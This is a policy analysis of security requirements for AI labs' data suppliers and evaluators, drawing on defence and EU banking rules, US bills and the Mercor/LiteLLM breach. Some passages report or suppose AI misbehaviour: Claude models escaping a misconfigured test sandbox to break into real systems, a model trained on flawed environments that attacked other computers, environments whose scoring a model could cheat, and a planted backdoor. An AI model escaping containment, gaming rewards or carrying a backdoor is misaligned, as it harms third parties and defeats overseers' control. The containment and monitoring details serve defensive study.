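Pentagon officials decide what information a contract involves and state the required security level in the call for bids. A bidder works out which of its systems will hold the information, has those systems assessed at that level, and records the result in a government database. A senior executive must confirm every year that the company still complies. If the executive knowingly gives a false confirmation, the government can sue the company under the False Claims Act for three times what the government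 lost.

Before the winner hires a subcontractor, it must check that the subcontractor has the right level for the information it will receive. For example, a shipbuilder with a Level 2 contract needs a Level 2 subcontractor if it will share drawings of a valve, but Level 1 is enough if it will share only a delivery schedule. Each subcontractor must apply the same rule to its own subcontractors. Companies that sell only off-the-shelf products are exempt.

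A separate Pentagon clause requires a subcontractor that holds controlled information to report a breach to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, and to give the report's number to the company that hired it as soon as practicable. No American AI law imposes either duty on a lab's data suppliers.

The Pentagon first relied on contracts alone. From the end of 2017, contractors with controlled information had to promise to meet the 110 measures, but mostly nobody checked. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting them. The Pentagon announced CMMC that year but began putting it in contracts only on 10 November 2025. Under its timetable, outside assessments for Level 2 began to phase in on 10 November 2026, Level 3 follows a year later, and the scheme applies in full from November 2028. A flow-down clause without outside checks might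 well fail in the same way at AI suppliers, and adding those checks took the Pentagon years.

The Pentagon can also refuse to buy from a company that lacks the required level. Most of a lab's customers have no such requirement, so authorisation for federal use is the closest match among RAND's approaches. To cover labs that do not sell to the government, Congress would have to replace the threat of losing a contract with fines or a power to suspend work.

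### How EU banks answer for their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial companies fully responsible for meeting its rules even when an outside firm runs their technology. A bank must assess a technology supplier before signing a contract and keep a register of all such contracts. If a supplier supports an important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement. If an incident at the supplier affects the bank, the supplier must help, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

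Banks send their registers to the authorities every year, which lets supervisors see how many banks depend on the same company. The three European financial supervisory authorities used this information to choose the suppliers they would oversee directly. They published their first list of designated suppliers on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

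One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authority cannot directly force the supplier to adopt a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the supplier's service.

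Direct oversight makes up for a weakness in contracts, which is that some customers lack the power to negotiate security terms. A small bank has little hope of getting special terms from Amazon, and even a large lab may struggle to do so when it needs all the computing power it can get. Data suppliers depend more on the labs, but each lab sees only its own dealings with a supplier. Only someone who oversees the whole supplier can see how well it keeps competing labs' secrets separate.

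The EU's test for choosing these companies would need to change to work for AI. It considers how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services and how easily banks could replace the supplier. The same test would miss most data suppliers to AI labs, because the labs' models keep running without them. A test based on what each supplier holds would work better, and labs could report that information in registers like the ones banks keep.

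### What the bills in Congress would do

Four proposals in Congress would put new duties on labs. Any that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to introduce them again.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) would require labs to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before release, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). That access would include the weights and the software needed to run the model. A lab that failed to provide it could face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The official record lists the legal definition of critical infrastructure among the laws the bill cites, but the summary does not mention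 any plan to designate AI as critical infrastructure.

All the duties that King & Spalding describes fall on the company that provides the model, and none concerns the security of its suppliers. The bill could increase the number of outside organisations with access to model weights, since the NSA would need the weights for its tests. Another summary of the bill, PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, mentions new incident databases, which could be useful for recording supplier breaches if someone were required to report them.

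The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more to do with security. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers cybersecurity for unreleased weights, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. It counts any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws count such access only if it results in injury. Stealing weights from a cloud provider would therefore count immediately, but stealing rubrics and instructions from a data supplier still would not.

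The bill's list of what a framework should contain does not mention training data or the companies that supply it. Like California's law, the bill does not treat a model as deployed when a lab gives it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. However, an organisation that wants a licence to assess the largest labs must name the subcontractors it plans to use and describe their technical qualifications. The drafters could have asked labs for similar information about the firms that write their training data.

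The July text leaves a way to add supplier duties later. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these must cover "at a minimum" the subjects on the bill's list. So the under secretary could arguably require flow-down clauses too, though a lab might challenge this in court. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

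Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent organisations to check models. A regulator that can refuse a release could in principle ask how the lab protected the model at its suppliers, but Hashim and colleagues mention no such condition. As evaluators with access to unreleased models, the independent organisations would also need to meet any supplier rules.

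The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' statement, outlines required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. In it, Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". The draft would also place government evaluators inside the labs and require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues describe these measures but don't mention suppliers.

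One part of the draft could still affect suppliers indirectly, by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a data supplier's employee planted a backdoor, and the finished model later broke into another company's network. The lab might have to pay even though the fault began at the supplier, so it would have a strong reason to check the supplier's work. The liability rule would not give the lab a similar reason to guard against theft, because copying rubrics does not cause a model to take any action.

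Supplier duties may be easier to add to this draft than to the others, because Representative Don Beyer has asked experts for comments on the text. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the task force asked those auditors to review supplier contracts, labs could start adding flow-down clauses without waiting for Congress.

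### One data supplier with three kinds of project

Suppose a data supplier has three projects for the same lab. In the first, workers describe photographs for a training set that the lab plans to publish. In the second, lawyers write rubrics for the lab's next model. In the third, biologists and security researchers rate answers from an unreleased model with no misuse filters.

A scheme like CMMC would put the projects in separate tiers: public, confidential and highly sensitive. No law prescribes controls for these tiers, but a plausible set might look like this:

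| Control | Public | Confidential | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Anyone with a working account | People whose identity the supplier has checked, with repeat checks at login | A short list of vetted people whom the lab has approved |
| Device | Their own laptop | Their own laptop, connected to a remote desktop that blocks copying | A laptop that the supplier manages, in an approved place |
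| Storage | The supplier's ordinary systems | Encrypted, apart from other labs' projects, with a deletion date | The lab's own systems only |
| Keys | Ordinary passwords | A separate login for each worker, with a second factor, ending with the project | The same, with a cap on requests and live monitoring by the lab |
| Outside software | Routine security updates | A full list of components, with fixed versions | The same, on isolated machines |
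| Checks for poisoning | Review of samples and tests of trained models | The same | The same |
| Subcontractors | Allowed | Allowed if they meet this tier | Only with the lab's consent |
| Notice of a breach | 72 hours | 24 hours | Immediately |
| Who checks the controls | The supplier, every year | An outside assessor, every three years | The lab or a government assessor, before work starts and every year after |

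Tiers save money because few projects need the strictest controls. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 workers, with 6,000 on public projects, 3,500 on confidential ones and 500 on highly sensitive ones. If workers on confidential projects get remote desktops at $600 a year each, those on highly sensitive projects get managed laptops at $1,500, and those on public projects get neither, the total is $2.85 million a year. Giving everyone a managed laptop would cost $15 million. These prices are illustrative, but the difference would be large at any realistic price.

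The row on poisoning is the same for every tier because CMMC grades information by its confidentiality, which has little to do with poisoning. A dishonest worker can corrupt a model just as well through descriptions of public photographs as through confidential rubrics, so anything that goes into training needs checking, whatever its tier.

The supplier also has to keep the tiers separate. CMMC lets a contractor confine controlled information to one part of its network and have only that part assessed. If a data supplier stores all three projects in one archive, the whole archive needs the strictest controls. A large collection of confidential projects may also need those controls, since it reveals more about the lab's plans than any one project does.

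In defence contracting, the government decides which tier each project belongs to. An AI lab would choose for itself, and could save money by labelling a confidential project as public. A regulator would therefore have to define the tiers and inspect a sample of the lab's choices.

### Subcontractors without a contract, and five audits of one supplier

A flow-down clause reaches a fourth party only if each company in the chain passes it on. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of passing the clause on and getting the next one to follow it. After three steps, the chance that the duty still holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The lab can improve these odds by requiring suppliers to name their subcontractors and get the lab's consent before hiring them. It can also insist on a term that lets it enforce the subcontractors' security promises directly.

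Even EU financial rules do not make a bank monitor its suppliers' whole chain of subcontractors. The supervisory authorities drafted an article on such monitoring, but the European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond what DORA authorised them to write. Under the final rules, a bank must still assess the risks before it lets a supplier subcontract an important function, and can end the contract if the supplier makes major changes to the subcontracting despite the bank's objection.

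None of this binds the volunteers who maintain free software libraries, so the company that installs a library must take on the duty. CMMC works this way, since a contractor must secure its own systems whatever software it runs on them. A lab could require its data suppliers to use fixed versions of outside libraries and keep passwords off machines that test new versions. It could then hold a supplier responsible for breaking these rules, even though nobody could sue the volunteers.

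Repeated audits would be a considerable burden if every lab did its own. Five labs that each audited the same 20 suppliers every year would carry out 100 audits, and a supplier's security staff might spend more time answering questionnaires than looking for intruders. If the labs all accepted the same certificate from each supplier, 20 audits would be enough. CMMC assessments already work this way, since a contractor can use one result for several customers if the assessment covers the systems used for their work.

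DORA also lets several banks save effort by auditing a shared supplier together. Banks may use certificates too, but for important functions they cannot rely on these alone indefinitely. Shared audits carry a risk for AI labs, because an auditor might see one lab's instructions while checking how the supplier protects another's. DORA addresses a similar problem for banks. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on a different way to prove that the controls work.

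There may not be enough qualified assessors for either method. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require yearly audits of large labs, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the certified assessors it depends on do not yet exist. Khan suggests that the government might assess the roughly five frontier labs faster and more independently itself. It could not easily assess all their suppliers too, but it could inspect the few that hold several labs' secrets, as the EU does with 19 technology companies, and leave the rest to private assessors as more assessors become available.

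## The case for leaving supplier security to labs and certifiers

Governments could also leave supplier security to the labs, which would decide what to demand of each supplier, and to private auditors, who would check that suppliers did what they had promised. A lab probably loses more than any other company when its training plans leak, so it has a strong reason to prevent leaks, and it knows which projects would hurt it most if they got out. It can also act quickly. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of the reported theft, whereas a regulator would normally have to notify a supplier and hear its side before suspending it.

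Labs can also write rules faster than the government. Congress passed CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyber incidents, in 2022, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put its reporting requirement into effect. Anthropic published new security practices for its outside testers on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing the incidents that prompted them.

The Trump administration has made the general case for self-regulation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 says the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according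 to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

The labs themselves sound less sure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the June order by saying that safety frameworks should be developed "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with yearly audits of large labs.

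All these people were talking about models. For suppliers, the argument depends on how much of the harm from a breach falls on the lab. The $2 million audit in the earlier example, which cut the annual chance of a breach by two percentage points, would pay for itself if a breach cost the lab more than $100 million. A leading lab could easily lose that much if a rival got a valuable training method, but hardly from the theft of routine rubrics. Labs should therefore protect their most sensitive projects fairly well out of self-interest. They have much less reason to protect things like the workers' passports, whose loss hurts the workers more than the lab.

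Labs could lower the cost by sharing audits. If four labs with the same supplier split one audit, each pays $500,000, and the audit is worth buying for any lab that would lose more than $25 million. Each lab might wait for the others to pay, but the supplier can solve that problem by buying the audit itself and adding the cost to its prices, as happens with security certificates.

A lab's incentive to check its suppliers is probably strongest for training environments, because a flawed one damages the lab's own product. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. It put them back only after fixing them. The company later deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80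 flawed environments, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its test system and attack other computers. Anthropic's account does not separate environments the company bought from those it built, but the company has the same reason to check both.

The market does not seem to punish careless suppliers heavily. Mercor lost Meta's business, but its annualised revenue still passed $2 billion in June, less than three months after the theft. Its other customers may have judged the damage small or had nobody else who could do the work. Either way, other data suppliers would not conclude from Mercor's experience that a breach would ruin them.

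### What mandates would cost small suppliers

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out of the market and harm American competitiveness. Their warning was about developers, but small suppliers could suffer more because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a rule costs every supplier $300,000 a year in assessors' fees and staff time. Mercor keeps perhaps $650 million a year after paying its experts, and would spend about 0.05% of that on compliance. A startup that earns $3 million a year from building training environments would spend 10% of its revenue.

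A security rule could worsen one of the main supplier risks, which is that a single breach can expose several labs at once. Under such a rule, some small suppliers would close or sell themselves to larger ones. Labs would have fewer suppliers to choose from, so more labs would share the same one.

This is a good argument against a uniform rule, but a weaker one against rules in general. A lab that insists on a certificate imposes much the same fixed cost on a startup as a regulator would. The lab can waive its requirement for a harmless project, but a regulator can also set lighter requirements for such projects, as the Pentagon does. Mitch and colleagues list two principles behind the security regimes they studied, one of which is proportionality, meaning that requirements fit a company's risk and its capacity to comply.

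Competitiveness also gives reasons both for and against regulation. American rules would not raise Chinese developers' costs, and those developers would gain some ground if the rules slowed American labs. They would also gain ground if they could buy the labs' training methods from someone who had stolen them from a poorly protected supplier.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The June order gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with the NSA deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

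- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly had a 90-day access period. The final order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. It also creates no new civil liability, as the law firm Cooley explains in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). A lab can therefore stay out without penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that do so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access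 to federal cybersecurity resources.

The order does not mention data suppliers, evaluators or contractors. The only outside organisations with early access under it are the trusted partners, and it sets no security conditions for them. But it does make the government's access to a model subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those terms are sensible for anyone who handles an unreleased model, and a lab could put them in an evaluator's contract.

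The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The patches could indirectly help suppliers that run the same software. The clearinghouse would probably be less useful against malware that an attacker plants in an update, as happened with LiteLLM, because victims get infected by installing updates promptly.

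Labs that take part may face questions about their suppliers anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says participating companies could face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and adversarial test results. It also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The government would then be another outside party whose breach could expose several labs at once.

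The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that it had been ready by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

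People who had attended or heard about the briefings revealed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During its 30-day review, the government would limit employees' access to the model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. A lab would want such controls at an evaluator, but they reportedly apply to the government's own review, and a supplier that wanted to copy them could not read them.

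Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy weakens the voluntary approach because customers, insurers and journalists cannot hold a lab to promises they have never seen.

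Even some supporters of light regulation were uneasy about the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "a step in the right direction" but criticised its lack of clear criteria for a covered frontier model, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The Register adds that the administration would in effect help pick which companies join restricted programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing. A company could therefore gain early access through political favour, even if another would guard the model better.

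The September accord is public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it too.
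4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers covers what a supplier must do to protect a lab's secrets. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to set common terms for suppliers.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

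Anthropic's practices for its partners are the most detailed example of a lab setting security terms for suppliers itself. The company wrote them after Claude models reached the internet from a third party's misconfigured test environment and broke into real systems. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new practices before the tests resumed.

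By default, a hacking test runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own API. The evaluator keeps the API keys outside the sandbox, where the model cannot reach them, and checks the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

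Before the test, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The evaluator tells the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise these checks closely and run them without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that each task is possible, because a model whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish, possibly on someone else's computer.

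Every prompt explicitly states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Evaluators phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which remain clear even if a flaw in the sandbox allows access. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and the model finds a connection, it may treat the websites it reaches as part of the simulation.

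In live monitoring, another model or a set of rules checks the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. If the tested model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the test.

The practices apply in full wherever partners run hacking-related tests with their own sandboxes, agents or testing software. They do not apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was still writing companion practices for organisations with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows the evaluators' practices internally.

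This is good evidence that a lab can write detailed rules quickly. A regulator would have struggled to specify the wording of prompts, and even more to revise it a few months later. But the practices mainly keep a model from getting out. They do not cover how evaluators should vet staff, protect their notes, bind subcontractors or report a stolen login, and they do not apply to data suppliers. Anthropic also describes no outside check on whether partners comply.

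The episode also counts against the claim that labs know which access matters. In spring 2026 Anthropic ran a company-wide security drive and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Although Anthropic had the motive, money and staff to find the weakness, it did so only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

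An evaluator that works for several labs would prefer one set of rules to a different set from each lab. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be a natural place to agree on one. Common rules would also make it harder for an evaluator to favour the lab with the least demanding ones. But voluntary schemes are slow to get everyone to join. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting new models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

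### What auditors check, and what they miss

Labs cannot inspect every supplier themselves, so they often rely on security certificates. The two best known are SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed, and ISO 27001, an international standard. SOC 2 is technically an auditor's report, though companies usually call it a certification.

| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
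|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Whether security controls are suitably designed on one date | Whether they also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Whether the company has a working system for finding and managing security risks |
| Who signs | A licensed accounting firm | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| How long it lasts | It describes a single date | Companies usually renew it every year | Three years, with yearly check-ups |
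| What a customer sees | A report, usually in confidence | A report that lists the tests and any failures | A short certificate that states what it covers |

For SOC 2, the supplier describes its systems and the controls it uses to meet the institute's criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, while those for confidentiality, privacy, availability and accurate processing are optional. The auditor then gathers evidence. For example, if the supplier says it closes accounts within a day of a worker's departure, the auditor picks some people from a list of those who left and checks when their accounts were closed. For ISO 27001, the auditor first reviews the company's documents, including its risk assessment, and then interviews staff and checks that they follow the procedures. The company has to justify leaving out any of the 93 controls listed in the standard.

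A genuine certificate can still miss a great deal. Suppose 5,000 workers left a data supplier last year and it forgot to close 2% of their accounts. An auditor who checks 25 of those workers at random will find nothing wrong with a probability of

0.98^25 ≈ 60%,

although 100 former workers can still log in.

The supplier also chooses what the audit covers, so it might include its payment system but leave out the servers that hold labs' instructions. A SOC 2 report may exclude the controls at the supplier's own suppliers (the "carve-out method"), so a lab may learn little about these fourth parties. Neither scheme bans personal laptops or measures how strong an attacker the supplier could withstand, so a certified supplier might be at the first or the third of RAND's security levels. The auditors also don't read rubrics to check whether someone has poisoned them.

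A careful lab can get more out of certificates by requiring the SOC 2 confidentiality criteria, naming the systems the audit must cover, and reading the list of failed tests. Many customers probably only ask whether a supplier has the certificate.

### The dispute over Delve

All this assumes that someone actually did the audit. LiteLLM had used a startup called Delve for its security certifications. Delve sold software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits and helps companies through them. On 19 March 2026, an anonymous accuser alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions that audit firms merely approved, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant.

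The accusations rest partly on leaked draft reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, an article that sides with the accuser, states that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. Auditors often work from templates, so shared wording proves less than it may seem to. Identical test results for different companies would be much more damaging.

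Delve denied the allegations, saying "We have never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications (Infinity Compliance, 2026). It also said that what the accuser called pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). These statements may be true, but customers' reports would still be worthless if the auditors signed whatever the software produced. Accorp, an audit firm named in the dispute, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

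Delve later "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split in a post, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. WeMoral also mentions a class action. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the audits were fake, so the central allegations remain unproven.

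Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company had turned to Vanta, a Delve competitor, to renew both certifications and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced a new SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Context AI, another former Delve customer, also moved to Vanta and hired a new audit firm. Hackers had used a breach at Context AI to get into the systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*.

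The two breaches are weak evidence that the certificates were to blame. IANS Research writes that hundreds of companies may be relying on the disputed reports. If Delve had 400 customers and each had a 3% chance of a breach in any year, about 12 would be breached each year even if every audit had been excellent.

Mercor said that it had never been a direct customer of Delve. If so, a lab could have read Mercor's security reports closely without learning anything about Delve, because the doubtful certificate belonged to a company two steps away from the lab. The lab would have had to ask which outside software Mercor used and how each maker had earned its certificates, and few customers ask this about a free library.

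Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that customers left Delve within weeks, much faster than a regulator would have finished an investigation. Government schemes can fail too, as the Pentagon found when many contractors promised to meet its security standard and did not. But Delve's customers began leaving only after an anonymous accuser came forward with leaked files. The customers, their auditors and the companies that accepted the reports had apparently not raised the alarm, even though anyone who received reports from several Delve clients could have compared them.

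Certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. A supplier that wants a quick certificate can look for a lenient firm. WeMoral writes that the SOC 2 process normally takes six to twelve months and that Delve promised the same result in days. That promise attracted customers, but perhaps should have made more of them suspicious. American states license the accountants who sign SOC 2 reports and can discipline them, so this private system depends partly on public authorities.

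IANS Research notes that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable. That gives labs a reason to check their suppliers more closely. For the few suppliers that hold their most valuable secrets, labs could choose the auditor, pay for the audit and receive the results directly.

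## Does a supplier breach cripple anything, or does it leak secrets?

How far the government should go depends partly on how badly a supplier breach can hurt the country. Most industries officially listed as critical infrastructure provide things people would soon miss, such as power and water. A breach at a data supplier seldom stops anything, since the thieves copy files while the supplier keeps working. Sceptics of designation can fairly call that a commercial loss. Supporters can reply that the files are part of the country's lead in AI, which it could lose without any outage. The breach at Mercor in March 2026 is the best-documented case for testing both views.

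### From a security scanner to Mercor's servers

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner from the Israeli company Aqua Security. Many software projects run Trivy automatically in their pipelines, the systems that test, package and publish new code. Pipelines hold many passwords and keys because they log in to other services. From about 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used a corrupted version of Trivy to steal those passwords and keys.

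LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. Willison (2026), a programmer writing the day the attack became public, thought the attackers had probably obtained LiteLLM's login for PyPI, the public store from which Python programmers install packages. The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM there on 24 March. One ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM, and the other ran it whenever Python started. SOCRadar, a security company, adds that people could unknowingly install a malicious version through another tool that depends on LiteLLM. The malware sent the attackers any passwords and keys it found.

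The malicious versions stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. At the download rate TechInformed reports, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 87,000 times in that period. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so probably far fewer organisations installed the malware.

Mercor was one of them. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers on file in Massachusetts, the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March. The letter calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy. The Next Web dated the malicious release to 27 March, but the intruder already had access by then.

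Lapsus$ claimed the theft on 30 March, and Mercor confirmed a breach the next day. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, described Mercor as the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had hit it. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor's spokeswoman did not immediately answer questions about Lapsus$. It is still unclear how Lapsus$ got the files, though Nolan cites security researchers who thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with the group.

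### What the thieves claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, draws on press reports to divide the data into about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. If that is right, more than three-quarters of the data concerned workers, and no category consisted of labs' datasets or instructions.

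The amount of data taken is a poor guide to what the labs lost, however. An hour of video takes up about a gigabyte, while ten pages of plain text take up about 30 kilobytes. Ten pages of instructions for each of 1,000 projects would take up less space than two minutes of video. Such instructions could easily be among the internal data. The samples that Lapsus$ published included what appeared to be Slack messages and internal tickets, in which staff might well discuss a customer's project.

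| | What attackers, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports claimed | What Mercor has confirmed | What is still not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | The corrupted LiteLLM | The same, with access from 24 to 30 March | How Lapsus$ got the data |
| Amount taken | About 4 terabytes | That the intruder downloaded data | The amount |
| Workers affected | More than 40,000 people, including some customers | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | The number |
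| Labs' material | Datasets and details of secret projects | A "very limited" impact on customer information | Which labs and which files |

The figure of 40,000 comes from a lawsuit that Lisa Gill filed on 1 April. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes the figure as an estimate in the complaint. It doesn't contradict Mercor's wording, since 40,000 would be 0.8% of five million.

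Other workers sued too. HR Dive found at least four such cases in federal court in northern California in April, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* put the total at seven or more by 23 April. Some plaintiffs also alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies might own. If the last allegation were true, a lab's model could contain another company's trade secrets. A Texas suit also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, the startup that handled its security certificates, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor has called the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. No court appears to have ruled on the facts.

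Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had finished its investigation and found no evidence that anyone had used the workers' data for fraud. It offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring. It explained the limited effect on customers by saying that many operate on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. That is plausible, and outside investigators helped, but Mercor has an obvious interest in the answer. It told each customer what it had found about that customer's data, and none of the labs seems to have published its findings.

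### Labs that stayed and the one that left

Within days, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated, and Anthropic did not comment publicly. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is false if Meta counts as a frontier lab.

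No lab appears to have reported that the breach delayed a training run or interrupted a service. Labs seldom announce that a model is late, so their silence is little evidence that training stayed on schedule. It is much better evidence that services kept running, because users would have noticed an outage.

A lab can also store training data, such as rubrics and sample answers, for weeks before using it, whereas customers use electricity as soon as it is generated. Once the model is trained, it runs without that data. If a supplier closed for a month, its customers might not be affected until their stock ran low.

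Meta could leave more easily than most labs because it partly owns Scale AI. But OpenAI had also left a major supplier the year before. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale within days of Meta's investment. Neither departure visibly delayed a model, so a lab can probably replace any single supplier if it has time and other suppliers to turn to.

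Replacing several suppliers at once would be much harder. If one lab leaves Mercor, Surge can recruit some of the experts Mercor no longer needs. But no supplier would have much spare capacity if the same corrupted library disabled Mercor, Surge and Handshake in one week.

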